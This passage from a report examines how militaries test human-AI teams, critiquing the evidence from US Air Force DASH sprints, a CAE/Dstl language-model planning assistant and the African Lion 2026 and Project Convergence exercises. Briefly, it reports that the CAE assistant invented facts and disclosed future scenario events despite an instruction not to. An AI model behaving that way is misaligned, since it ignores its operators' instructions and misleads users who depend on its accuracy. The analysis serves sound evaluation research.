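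Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of images on which the operator switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the operator began wrong and the AI was right. In this test it was 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share on which the operator kept the right answer when the AI was wrong, which was two of six, or 33 per cent. This crew needs practice in standing by its own judgment. If most of the errors had been in the bottom row instead, the remedy would be better training in recognising trucks, or a better camera.

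Making operators commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may make them think harder than they would on a mission, where a box appears around the vehicle before they have formed any opinion. The review lists "cognitive forcing", which makes users engage with a problem before accepting advice, among the interventions that improved reliance. Testers could use the answer-first method to diagnose mistakes and score the team using the real interface.

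Some popular remedies have weaker support. Neither review found that explaining the AI's answers reliably helps, and Vaccaro's team found no significant effect from displaying its confidence. However, 20 of the 22 reliance experiments used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise. A confidence percentage beside each box may not solve the problem, but the drone's designers have reason to test it on trained operators.

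### Putting errors in deliberately

If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an operator who reviews 200 recommendations will encounter two errors on average, and has roughly a 13 per cent chance of encountering none. Catching two out of two is very weak evidence that an operator is good at spotting errors, since one who catches only a quarter of them would do that about once in 16 attempts. Collecting 50 errors that occur naturally would take about 5,000 recommendations.

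Testers therefore have to insert errors. They might replace 20 of the 200 recommendations with wrong ones, preferably mistakes that the real software made on other images. Crude errors, such as a box around an empty field, would make operators look more careful than they are. The test also needs enough operators, because one sergeant's responses to 20 errors show only how that sergeant performs.

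The raw score from a test with inserted errors can be badly misleading. Suppose an operator accepts 98 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations and catches 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If 10 per cent of the recommendations in the test are wrong, the team scores 94.2 per cent against 90 for the AI alone, so the operator appears to add 4.2 points. If the real error rate is 1 per cent, the same behaviour gives 97.6 per cent against 99, so the operator lowers the team's score by 1.4 points. Testers should use inserted errors to estimate how often the operator accepts good and bad advice, then use those rates to calculate the team's score at the error rate they expect in the field.

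Even that assumes that operators behave the same way at the raised error rate as at the natural one, and they probably don't. Someone who has just caught five errors will look hard for another, but someone who has seen 500 good recommendations may stop looking. One way to check is to give some operators a long run at the natural rate and insert a single error near the end. This takes many people because each supplies only one result, but it measures how operators handle the first failure after weeks without one, which is the situation that matters most with a reliable system.

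The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends that teams train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that they can keep working when the system fails. That recommendation concerns training, whereas a test needs errors the crew has not practised on.

### AI as a third kind of participant

The live, virtual and constructive (LVC) scheme has no obvious place for any of this. It classifies simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. Although Loper and Sitterle argue that the armed forces did not design it for people and AI working together, they want to keep it because military testers and trainers already think in its terms, and because experiments with real people can uncover interactions that an all-digital model would miss.

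They propose treating AI as another "actor", alongside people and conventional equipment. Each cell of the old scheme would then have a conventional version without adaptive AI and an extended version with it, making eight combinations. This includes the blank cell, which they label "Autonomy". A trial in which a soldier at a mock-up station worked with a simulated drone would change from conventional to extended virtual simulation if the drone's software learned from each rejection.

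The proposal is conceptual, and the two researchers ran no experiment to see whether the extra labels improve a test. The labels have a clear practical benefit, since anyone reading that a trial was "extended virtual" would know to ask what the software learned and when. But a label showing that AI is present gives little information about what the AI does. The researchers warn against treating all AI as the same, yet their scheme would put a swarm of cooperating drones and a single adaptive alarm in the same category.

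### Do testers need simulated AI?

Their scheme deliberately has no category for simulated AI, because they think testers should run a copy of the real program. Running the real program is good advice for measuring the drone software's accuracy, but not for every test of a team.

Inserting errors is the clearest case in which testers need a simulated AI instead of the real software. When a tester replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one, the operator is briefly working with a simulated AI. The real software is unsuitable because testers can't control how often it makes mistakes or on which images. Designers also need a simulated AI to learn whether the interface works before the real software exists. A colleague in the next room might draw the boxes by hand, for example. Testers also have to simulate the AI that controls enemy drones, because the enemy won't supply a copy.

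Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, seven of which used simulated AI. They call the approach well accepted but warn that it may not reproduce how a real system and its users behave. Testers can reduce that risk by replaying recorded output from the real software and moving its mistakes to the moments the test requires.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, go further and simulate the human as well. Their model tracks six quantities, including trust, workload, shared awareness and the authority delegated to the AI, as a planning team weighs expected civilian harm against the military advantage of a cyberattack on an air-defence network. One equation sets how fast the AI's authority changes:

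change in authority = (0.45 × trust) + (0.35 × shared awareness) − (0.25 × uncertainty)

The starting values are 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty. At these values the last two terms cancel, so authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18, entirely because of trust. The team struck a lawful balance at first in the simulated hour, but trust then collapsed faster than the oversight system could reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way.

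The researchers chose these numbers for a hypothetical case rather than measuring them in planning staffs. The equation also assumes that people delegate more when they trust more, although the trust people report is often a poor predictor of what they do. A model like this can help testers decide what to record, such as how quickly an operator takes back control after a surprise, but it can't predict what a real staff would do until someone has measured one.

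### Does fixed AI fit the old scheme?

Loper and Sitterle also argue that narrow AI, built for one task and unchanged after training, already fits conventional LVC because it behaves much like other automated engineering. The drone's truck detector is an example. They have a point about classification, since having a soldier watch simulated video at a mock-up station counts as a virtual simulation regardless of which software draws the detection boxes.

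But a team using fixed software can still have the problems that call for team measures. In the example of 100 recommendations, the software didn't change, and the team still did worse than the AI alone. The operator also adapts. After a month of good recommendations he or she may check them less, so the team's performance will drift even though the software is the same.

The extended scheme would hide this, because it would give a trial of the drone with its fixed detector the same label as a trial of a drone with an ordinary camera and no AI. A more useful dividing line would be whether the operator's decisions depend on the AI's output. That would include the truck detector and exclude software that, for example, only steadies the drone in wind.

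### What simulation standards would have to carry

In their 2025 follow-up, Holland and colleagues took the proposal to the people who write technical standards for linking simulators. These standards include the High Level Architecture, the Distributed Interactive Simulation protocols and TENA, an American architecture that connects test ranges with simulators. They asked simulation organisations to set rules on security and ethics, write guidelines for representing AI, define how different AI models should interact, develop measures of team performance and coordinate the work internationally.

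The paper's example is a rehearsal in which intelligence analysts and a swarm of drones hunt for a terrorist leader. A drone spots what may be clothing at the mouth of a cave and asks an analyst to confirm it. Then a helicopter crashes, and the swarm and the analysts have to split between the hunt and a rescue. This is a much richer test than accepting or rejecting boxes, because the drones also ask questions and each side redirects the other. Testers could measure how long the team took to split, whether any analyst lost track of which drones were doing what, and whether the hunt suffered. But the scenario is hypothetical, and the paper calls for measures of trust, situation awareness and mission effectiveness without proposing any.

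The standards matter to measurement because linked simulators mainly exchange facts about the battlefield, such as positions, speeds and weapons fired. Evaluators can't tell from these facts whether an operator relied on the AI appropriately. They need a record of each recommendation, the version of the software that made it, when it appeared on the screen, what the operator did and what was really there. Engineers can add these data to a simulation, but without an agreed format, every test team will record them differently, and nobody will be able to compare a British trial with an American one.

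### Training and turnover

Operators should know the equipment before a test, but the National Academies committee found no training material specifically for human-AI teams, although researchers know a great deal about training human teams. It described three established methods that researchers should try to adapt. Procedural training repeats a standard drill. Cross-training teaches people their teammates' jobs. Perturbation training deliberately disrupts the task so that the team has to adjust, and in some studies of human teams it worked better than cross-training.

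A drone operator could cross-train by marking trucks by hand in a few hundred frames and comparing the results with the software's. The comparison would show where the software tends to fail. It would also help with another problem the committee raised, which is that people often expect an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human one.

The committee listed ten research gaps, including how training affects trust within human-AI teams, and when to drill a team in standard procedures and when to expose it to variety. The committee also wanted simulators built for whole teams, and research on how people can learn their own role, the AI's behaviour and how to work with both without being overwhelmed. One gap, the difficulty of training with a system that can't understand ordinary language, has narrowed since 2022 as language models have improved, but it remains for the drone's detector, which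 can't answer questions about its mistakes.

Military crews change constantly, so a test of one well-practised crew may not describe the unit a year later. Suppose the software alone is right in 90 of 100 cases. An experienced operator catches six of its ten errors and a newcomer catches three, and both accept 95 per cent of its good advice. The experienced operator's team scores 91.5 and the newcomer's scores 88.5. A unit with equal numbers of each averages 90, the same as the software alone, but a test that used only experienced operators would have shown a benefit.

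Software updates cause a similar loss. An operator may have learned that the drone mistakes hay bales for trucks. If a new version stops doing that but starts confusing fuel tankers with milk tankers, the operator will keep checking the bales. The committee wanted training reassessed continually for this reason, and tests need continual reassessment too. Testers can include newcomers, swap operators partway through, and repeat part of the trial after an update with people who learned on the old version.

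Published experiments provide little help with turnover. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 studies partly by whether the team would be temporary or long-lasting. Some papers did not specify this, so Hughes and Habli had to judge it from the kind of task.

### Is "team" the right word?

Unlike a human teammate, the drone's software can't be blamed or object to a bad order. Calling it a teammate may encourage operators to expect judgment that it lacks or let commanders shift responsibility onto it. Loper and Sitterle acknowledge that some researchers avoid the word and that others treat the AI too much like a person. They use "team" only for systems deliberately designed to cooperate with humans so that together they achieve more than either could alone. Holland and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires the AI to be a near-peer sharing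 decisions and responsibility, which would exclude the drone that only recommends targets.

Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli examined 54 studies and found it applied both to a person checking an AI's face recognition at a door and to a crew flying reconnaissance missions with an AI. They sorted most of the studies into five types of team, according to features such as how members depend on each other and who leads. In 18 studies the human's role was to accept or reject an AI's recommendation, which many people would call using a tool. Most of the 54 studies involved one person and one AI. None combined several people with several AIs, as the drone-swarm scenario does, and only seven concerned aviation, the military or space.

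Testers would still need these measurements if they dropped the word "team", since an operator can over-rely on a tool, but dropping it would discourage them from borrowing results from a different kind of team. If the drone recommends and the operator decides, testers can find most of the problems between them by measuring acceptance rates and inserting errors. If the operator's decisions also change where the drone searches next, one mistaken rejection can send it away from the column, so testers have to follow the consequences through the rest of the mission.

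## What have experiments with military operators found?

Experiments on human-AI teams are most useful to armed forces when the participants do the job professionally. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of trials, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which air battle managers work with AI planning tools. Air battle managers direct aircraft and assign weapons from a screen. Software teams get two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one small part of that job. Each part comes from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

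### DASH 1: seven times faster, on the second try

The first sprint dealt with deciding which actions against something on the battlefield, such as an unidentified aircraft, are permissible, possible and desirable. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that four industry teams and one military team wrote the software, working with American and Canadian battle managers. The crew worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

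Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the series, said that the average decision time of people using the tools fell seven-fold. In the same statement, carried by AFCEA, a military electronics association, he said that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Only the seven-fold figure is for people using the software; the other results are for the software's output, whether or not anyone used it.

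The order of the runs also favoured the AI, because the crew used it in the second scenario, after practising on the first. The Air Force may have unintentionally made one scenario easier than the other. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain. The Air Force could have estimated that part by having half the crews use the AI first.

The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), quotes Cannon as saying that machine support can improve the quality of decisions. His figures support a narrower claim, that the software produced more answers with about the same number of errors per answer.

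### DASH 2: 6,000 options in an hour

In July 2025 six industry teams and one from the host, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, built tools to choose the best available weapon system for a known target. Developers watched crews make this choice unaided, then tested their software in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

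Officials have given very different figures for how much faster the software was than the operators. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, or 120 times as long. The software produced ten plans in that time and the operators three, so Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the software's advantage at 400-fold per plan. Colonel John Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the gain was 16-fold. A participating airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes. The Air Force has not explained why these figures differ.

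None of them measures how long a crew needs to reach a good decision. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading all 300 at five seconds each would take a battle manager 25 minutes, longer than the operators took to write three plans by hand. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but this makes the quality of the top few matter far more than the total. The Air Force didn't publish the quality of those top suggestions separately.

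According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious and said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements could be true if the people also made a lot of mistakes. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, a rate that would leave 1,800 invalid options in a list of 6,000. Ohlund estimated, without a second run, that a single fix would have raised the rate above 90 per cent.

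The mistakes could be hard to see. Claude gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared seeker without allowing for cloud. A battle manager who knows the weapon would probably catch this, but the scenario also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He valued the software because it suggested options he wouldn't have considered, but he was least equipped to check those suggestions.

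The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and how the crews worked together. The official account gives no figures, only the conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre of the process.

### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

The task in the third sprint, in September 2025, was to produce complete outline plans, which the Air Force calls courses of action. Seven software teams again took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

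The official release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the software produced recommendations up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 per cent of the best system's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The release also mentions plans produced in under a minute, which would be about 95 per cent faster than 19 minutes. The 90 and 97 per cent figures may come from different systems.

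Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated whether the plans were viable, but not who the evaluators were, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from software. A neatly formatted plan may look more competent than one typed in a hurry. The organisers also had an interest in the outcome, because Ohlund's team leads the programme that would use such tools and the squadron that hosted the sprint had entered its own software team. Independent officers could have removed these doubts fairly easily by marking the plans without knowing their source.

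The comparison is between the best system and typical human performance. Picking the best of several results exaggerates performance, even when the results differ only by luck. If seven tools were all 80 per cent reliable and each wrote 30 plans, the top scorer would on average reach about 90 per cent. Luck can't plausibly turn a 48 per cent tool into a 97 per cent one over 30 plans, so the winning system probably outperformed the typical crew on these problems. But the release doesn't include the number of plans or the scores of the other six tools and the best human crew.

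People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that, before the timed test, the developers of the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written sections into a form their software could use. The operators had to rely on memory, and under pressure they often forgot details or got them wrong. Some of the gap between the tool and the operators may therefore come from well-organised data, which might also help people working without AI. Testers could check this by giving a third group of operators the organised data and an ordinary search box.

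Ohlund acknowledged that the exercise was hard for the human participants. They had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, using unclassified approximations of the data they would have at work. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They would probably have done better than 48 per cent with familiar problems and data. A real war could also present them with unfamiliar problems, so the conditions were not unreasonable, though they don't represent ordinary work.

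The headline figures also don't measure how well people did with the tools. The 97 per cent is for software alone and the 48 per cent for people alone, although the Air Force intends people to make the final decisions. As with the drone's truck detector, the tool is so accurate that a crew could improve the results only slightly by correcting errors, but could make them much worse by rejecting good plans. Recognising a sound plan is easier than writing one, so a crew that writes viable plans only half the time may still be a good judge of them, but the published results don't show whether this is so.

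Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was sceptical of the tools at first but came to trust them more. She described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. Her account suggests that crews might finish such software's plans themselves, rather than only approve or reject them. Measurements of how fast the software produces a draft don't include the time this takes.

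Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (information fabricated by the AI). But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a mistake from the previous sprint was a weapon that would not have worked in cloud. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed such mistakes.

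Even a flawless tool would have sped up only part of the work. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If every step took equally long, cutting the time for one by 90 per cent would shorten the whole process by 7 per cent. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### MASH: three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, another matched weapons and other capabilities to those actions, and a third built full plans around the matches. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used three tools from different teams. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle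 managers on problems covering air, space, cyber, sea and land.

Linking the tools makes the trial more realistic but errors harder to trace. If three linked tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and go uncorrected, only 73 per cent of the final plans will be free of error. A bad plan may come from a wrong assumption two tools earlier, so testers need to score what each tool passes on as well as the finished plan.

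All the tools shared one interface, so the screen looked the same whichever company's software was running. This is good experimental practice because it keeps evaluators from mistaking a better-designed screen for better AI. In service, though, operators who had learned how the old software behaved might not notice that it had changed. This is more likely because the Air Force wants to be able to swap tools freely.

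Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could complete five or six. By then the team had practiced for a week, and developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the software in response to their comments. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans in the second week. Better software, more skilled operators and growing familiarity with the scenario could each have contributed to these gains.

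The operators also evaluated the software. They were well placed to spot a plan that no pilot could fly, but by the second week they were judging software they had helped to shape. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data was still being analyzed and that early trends showed significantly faster decisions.

Another DASH followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools, as well as software that immediately showed developers and operators the measurements from each run. Quick feedback helps developers improve a tool, but in an evaluation it would encourage people to work towards whatever was being measured. The account includes no numerical results.

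The DASH results published so far don't show whether human-machine teams outperform any person or machine working alone, because they don't include the three scores needed to compare people, machines and teams. Frost told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that teams would do better. That may be true of battle management, where people and software seem to have different weaknesses. But in the 106 mostly civilian experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, teams did worse on average than the better of the person or machine alone.

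### A planning assistant that distracted its users

A small British experiment did measure what people achieved with and without AI, and the results were much less favourable to the AI. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025), Price, Coutino and colleagues connected language models to GESI, a constructive simulator made by their company, CAE. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) advised on the threats and co-wrote the paper.

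The participants had to protect a sensitive site next to a waterway. They commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. When a threat appeared, they sent a unit to find out what it was, such as a lost civilian or an armed intruder, and then sent whatever was needed to respond.

The assistant used three OpenAI language models, all old by the standards of late 2026. At the start, o1 took about two minutes to write an overall plan from the mission's goals, the list of threats and US Army manuals. A faster model monitored the simulator's event log and suggested the next step within about ten seconds of a change. GPT-4o answered typed questions.

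Ten CAE employees took part, none with military experience. Each did one easy run and one hard run with the assistant, and one of each without it. The easy runs had five threats, one after another, and the hard runs had 14, some at the same time. The researchers varied the order of the runs to balance out the effects of practice, which DASH 1 did not do.

| Average result | Easy, no AI | Easy, with AI | Hard, no AI | Hard, with AI |
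|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

In the hard runs, people with the assistant investigated about nine of the 14 threats, compared with nearly 12 without it. This difference was statistically significant, but those in threats resolved, response times and overall workload were not. The paper's conclusion that performance was comparable across conditions is too generous to the assistant, given the drop in investigations.

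Eye-tracking data may explain this result. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They seldom gained much from the assistant, since they asked it only about one substantive question per run on average. It also had no data on where the units were, so it could not suggest sending the nearest one.

The researchers read the logs and judged most of the assistant's suggestions credible, though they didn't formally score accuracy. The assistant invented some facts, such as placing the main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and telling a user that more armed units were available when there was only one. It also revealed future events to participants who asked, because the planning model had received the scenario files. An instruction not to do this worked only some of the time. Users still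 did no better, even though the assistant had information about upcoming threats that no fielded system would have.

The experiment was too small, and its participants too inexperienced, to predict how a military crew would perform. The task was also simple enough that people may not have needed advice. But CAE was testing its own product on its own staff and published an unfavourable result, which makes the finding more believable. A newer model would probably make up less information and answer faster, but that alone would not stop a panel of text from drawing a user's eyes away from the map. The researchers suggest remedies that include a better interface and closer integration with the simulator.

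DASH 3 scored plans, and the CAE assistant might also have done well on that measure, since most of its suggestions were credible. But the problem appeared in the simulator's record of what happened to each threat.

### Two older controlled experiments

Earlier academic studies had tighter controls than DASH, but much weaker AI or none. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers put crews of a pilot, a navigator and a photographer in a simulated drone control station, where they communicated by text. In some crews, a computer model of human thinking replaced the pilot. Those crews did as well on the overall mission as crews of three ordinary participants, but processed their targets less efficiently. Crews whose pilot was an experimenter trained to coordinate well generally did better than both.

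That synthetic pilot had very limited language, so the result is weak evidence of what a modern AI could do in the same role. Including an expert pilot is worth copying because it showed how much an ordinary crew could improve, which a comparison between ordinary people and a machine cannot show. A future DASH could include a crew advised by an experienced planner. If the planner helped as much as the software did, the benefit might come from having a second opinion.

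In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no crew around them and no lives at stake. The finding depends less on the quality of any particular AI than the synthetic-pilot study's does, because it concerns how people treat advice labelled as coming from AI. Public attitudes may still have shifted since the survey, as far more people now use AI every day. The finding gives military testers a reason to record how much each operator knows about AI. A crew with a few days' introduction to a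 tool might rely on it more than beginners or experts would, though general knowledge of AI differs from experience with one planning tool.

### Who catches the bad plan?

The experiments differ most in what they can reveal about people's performance with AI.

| Experiment | Speed | Quality | Workload | Catching AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Crew's decision time, always with AI second | Software's answers compared with people's | No published figures | No published figures |
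| DASH 2 | Mainly the software's time to produce options | Approximate accuracy of the software | Measured, but no published figures | No published figures |
| DASH 3 | Software's time compared with people's | Best software compared with typical people | No published figures | No published figures |
| MASH | Early trends and one captain's estimate | Reported improvement in the second week | No published figures | Operators looked for faults; no published rate |
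| CAE and Dstl | Response times, with order balanced | Threats investigated and resolved | Questionnaire and eye tracking | Researchers noted errors; no rate for users |

The evidence on speed is the strongest. Software produced options faster than people in every DASH experiment for which the Air Force gave figures, by margins too large for flaws in the experimental design to explain. The evidence on quality is mixed, and the only published numbers on workload come from ten civilians.

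The last column matters most for safety because Claude and Ohlund both describe a human decision as the safeguard against a bad plan. The organisers could measure how well that safeguard works by slipping bad plans from earlier sprints into the list, such as using an infrared weapon under cloud, and counting how many the battle managers approve.

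## Can an exercise or mission rehearsal serve as a test?

The DASH sprints took place indoors, on problems the organisers had prepared. In a field exercise, headquarters staff use similar software while also dealing with heat, failing radios and thousands of soldiers on the move. These conditions can expose faults that no sprint would, but only if somebody is looking for them.

Armed forces and companies say they have "tested" a system after any of four different kinds of event. The table describes the usual case for each.

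| | Demonstration | Training exercise | Mission rehearsal | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Show what a system can do | Prepare units for war in general | Prepare one force for one operation | Find out whether typical users can do their job with the system |
| **Who controls the scenario** | Company or sponsoring office | Exercise director | Commander of the operation | Testers |
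| **Repeatability** | High, but in favourable conditions | Low, because events depend on what both sides do | A few runs, as time allows | Planned repeats under varied conditions |
| **Independent evaluation** | Rare | Observers mainly assess the unit | Rare; the commander's staff judge the result | Yes |
| **Recorded data** | Whatever the sponsor chooses | Enough to debrief the unit | Enough to correct the plan | Ideally, each AI output, the user's response and the true situation |
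| **If the system fails** | The company may lose a sale | The unit works around it | The commander changes the plan | Fielding may stop or wait for a fix |

One event can be both an exercise and a test. On 30 April 2026, American paratroopers practised with AI-powered vehicles in the Moroccan desert. *US Soldiers test autonomous systems during African Lion 26 in Morocco* (Kamara, 2026) describes the day as both training for the soldiers and an opportunity to test the vehicles.

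### Why training gets in the way of finding faults

An exercise director with thousands of people in the field has to keep them usefully occupied. If the reconnaissance drone's software crashes on the first morning, the director will sensibly tell the crew to carry on with the plain video. The crew gets good practice at working without the software, but testers learn nothing more about it that day. The testers would rather stop, recreate the crash and find its cause, even if that keeps an infantry company waiting.

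Trainers may also make the enemy easier to find. If a drone unit is practising tracking supply columns, the exercise director may order the opposing force to drive some trucks down the main road at noon. This gives the unit the practice it needs, but it means the software is tested on targets that a real enemy would have hidden.

The results are even harder to interpret when developers on site change the software during the exercise. Say the drone flies 12 missions, its software fails on two of the first four, the developer fixes it overnight, and the other eight missions succeed. The exercise report might give a success rate of 83 per cent, but that figure combines an old version that failed half the time with a new one that hasn't failed yet. Eight successes are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of almost one in three for the new version.

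### African Lion 2026

African Lion is US Africa Command's largest annual exercise. The 2026 edition ran from 20 April to 8 May in Morocco, Ghana, Senegal and Tunisia, with more than 5,600 people from over 40 countries. The US Army announced that more than 40 companies would bring equipment, including ten systems for running a headquarters.

Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that one decision during the exercise took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. Staff in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Maven, a Palantir system that sifts battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

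At face value, the process was 40 to 60 times faster. That speed could matter a great deal, because a slow decision about a moving target is often wrong by the time anyone fires.

But the figure covers one decision, and Leonguerrero compared it with an estimate of past practice, not with a second team doing the same task without the software. He also managed the innovation project that brought the companies to Morocco. CBS did not report when the clock started, how many possible targets the software offered, or how much of the three minutes the approving officer had for checking. It also did not report whether the staff had picked the right target, which exercise organisers can usually check easily because they know where they put the targets.

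Accuracy matters more as decisions get faster. If a staff picks the wrong target one time in 20 and makes one decision every two hours, it will make a mistake about every 40 hours. If it decides every three minutes with the same error rate, it will make a mistake about every hour.

Military and industry sources also told CBS that Maven's users queried its data through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing does not cover generative models like this.

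### What African Lion's organisers recorded

The organisers planned to collect data by having soldiers complete digital surveys about the equipment. The Army would use the surveys to produce a scorecard for each company. The companies and the Army's command for Europe and Africa would receive the results to guide development and purchasing. *G-TEAD to test innovative deep attack and counterattack technology at African Lion* (Hepburn, 2026) describes a fuller plan for eight of the systems, which would combine soldiers' opinions with data from the equipment and experts' observations.

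Surveys are good for finding problems such as a screen that is unreadable in sunlight or a control that is awkward in gloves. They are much worse at finding the software's errors, because an operator who accepted a false target without noticing would probably rate the software highly. Comparing the equipment's data with a record of where the real targets were could reveal the mistake. The Army Test and Evaluation Command took part, so people with the skills to do this were present, but the Army's announcement does not describe their role.

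In the official closing account, DVIDS's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026), Sergeant Major Patrick Jeffrey said the trials had sped up decisions and shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The account contains no figures on errors.

Some of the exercise's other results depend less on accuracy. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri told CBS he estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 soldiers in one drill, doing the dangerous work of breaching enemy defences. A human operator still remotely controlled the gun on the robot that CBS described. Soldiers who stay out of range are safer regardless of how well the vehicle navigates, but the estimate doesn't show that the robots would get through real defences.

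Hepburn writes that the exercise also created opportunities for foreign sales, because dozens of countries were observing, and that her organisation's acquisition teams look for products they can deliver within 90 days of an exercise. The U.S. Army's earlier planning account, *New capabilities on horizon for African Lion 2026*, quotes an officer who wanted to move the best technologies from experiment to purchase to fielding as quickly as possible. Ninety days may be enough time for a better camera, but it leaves little time for an operational test of software that recommends targets. Congress doesn't require such a test for purchases below a certain size, so soldiers' scorecards may be much of the buyer's evidence.

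A proper test of the three-minute decision would have taken perhaps two of the exercise's 19 days. Testers would freeze the software and place 40 vehicles on the range, including some ambulances and decoys. One team would use Maven and another the older process, and they would swap methods halfway through. Army testers would keep the list of what was where, and the companies' engineers would stay out of the room. The Army would then know how fast and accurate each method was.

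### A free enemy in the Mojave

The largest event so far in Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments, took place at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that almost 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit. They fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, whose job is to play the enemy.

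Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British reconnaissance and strike brigade, said a trained opponent that could act freely made the event more demanding than a scripted simulation. Colonel Jim Howard, who heads the British Army's trials group, said heavy jamming helped commanders find the limits of new systems and learn to operate when communications failed. They described the conditions that a test of AI needs but gave no measurements of how well the AI worked in them.

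The faults in the newspaper's account are mostly physical. The temperature reached 50.5 degrees Celsius, lithium-ion batteries performed poorly, and one drone malfunctioned early on. Exercises expose this kind of failure well because everyone nearby can see it. AI errors are often invisible when they happen. If the software mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher, it draws the same box it would draw around a real launcher, and the crew may never learn that it was wrong.

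Results are also harder to interpret when the enemy is free to choose its own actions. If a division does well, the reason may be its new command software, a good colonel or a mistake by the other side. With more than 90 items to evaluate in ten days, organisers could hardly repeat each battle with one item removed. They could use the unscripted battle to find failures, then recreate those failures in a simulator and change one thing at a time.

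### Learning every 24 hours

The Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments bring together staff from different headquarters to try software that shares data between the services and with allies. Nextgov's *DOD's emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024) reports that an official described applying lessons within a 24-hour cycle during each experiment and every 90 days between experiments. That pace suits development, but a unit that receives the software afterwards still needs test results for the version it will use.

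Even good lessons help little if they aren't shared. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the department had not yet broadly shared lessons from this wider effort and lacked a framework for guiding investment and tracking progress. GAO recommended remedies for both problems.

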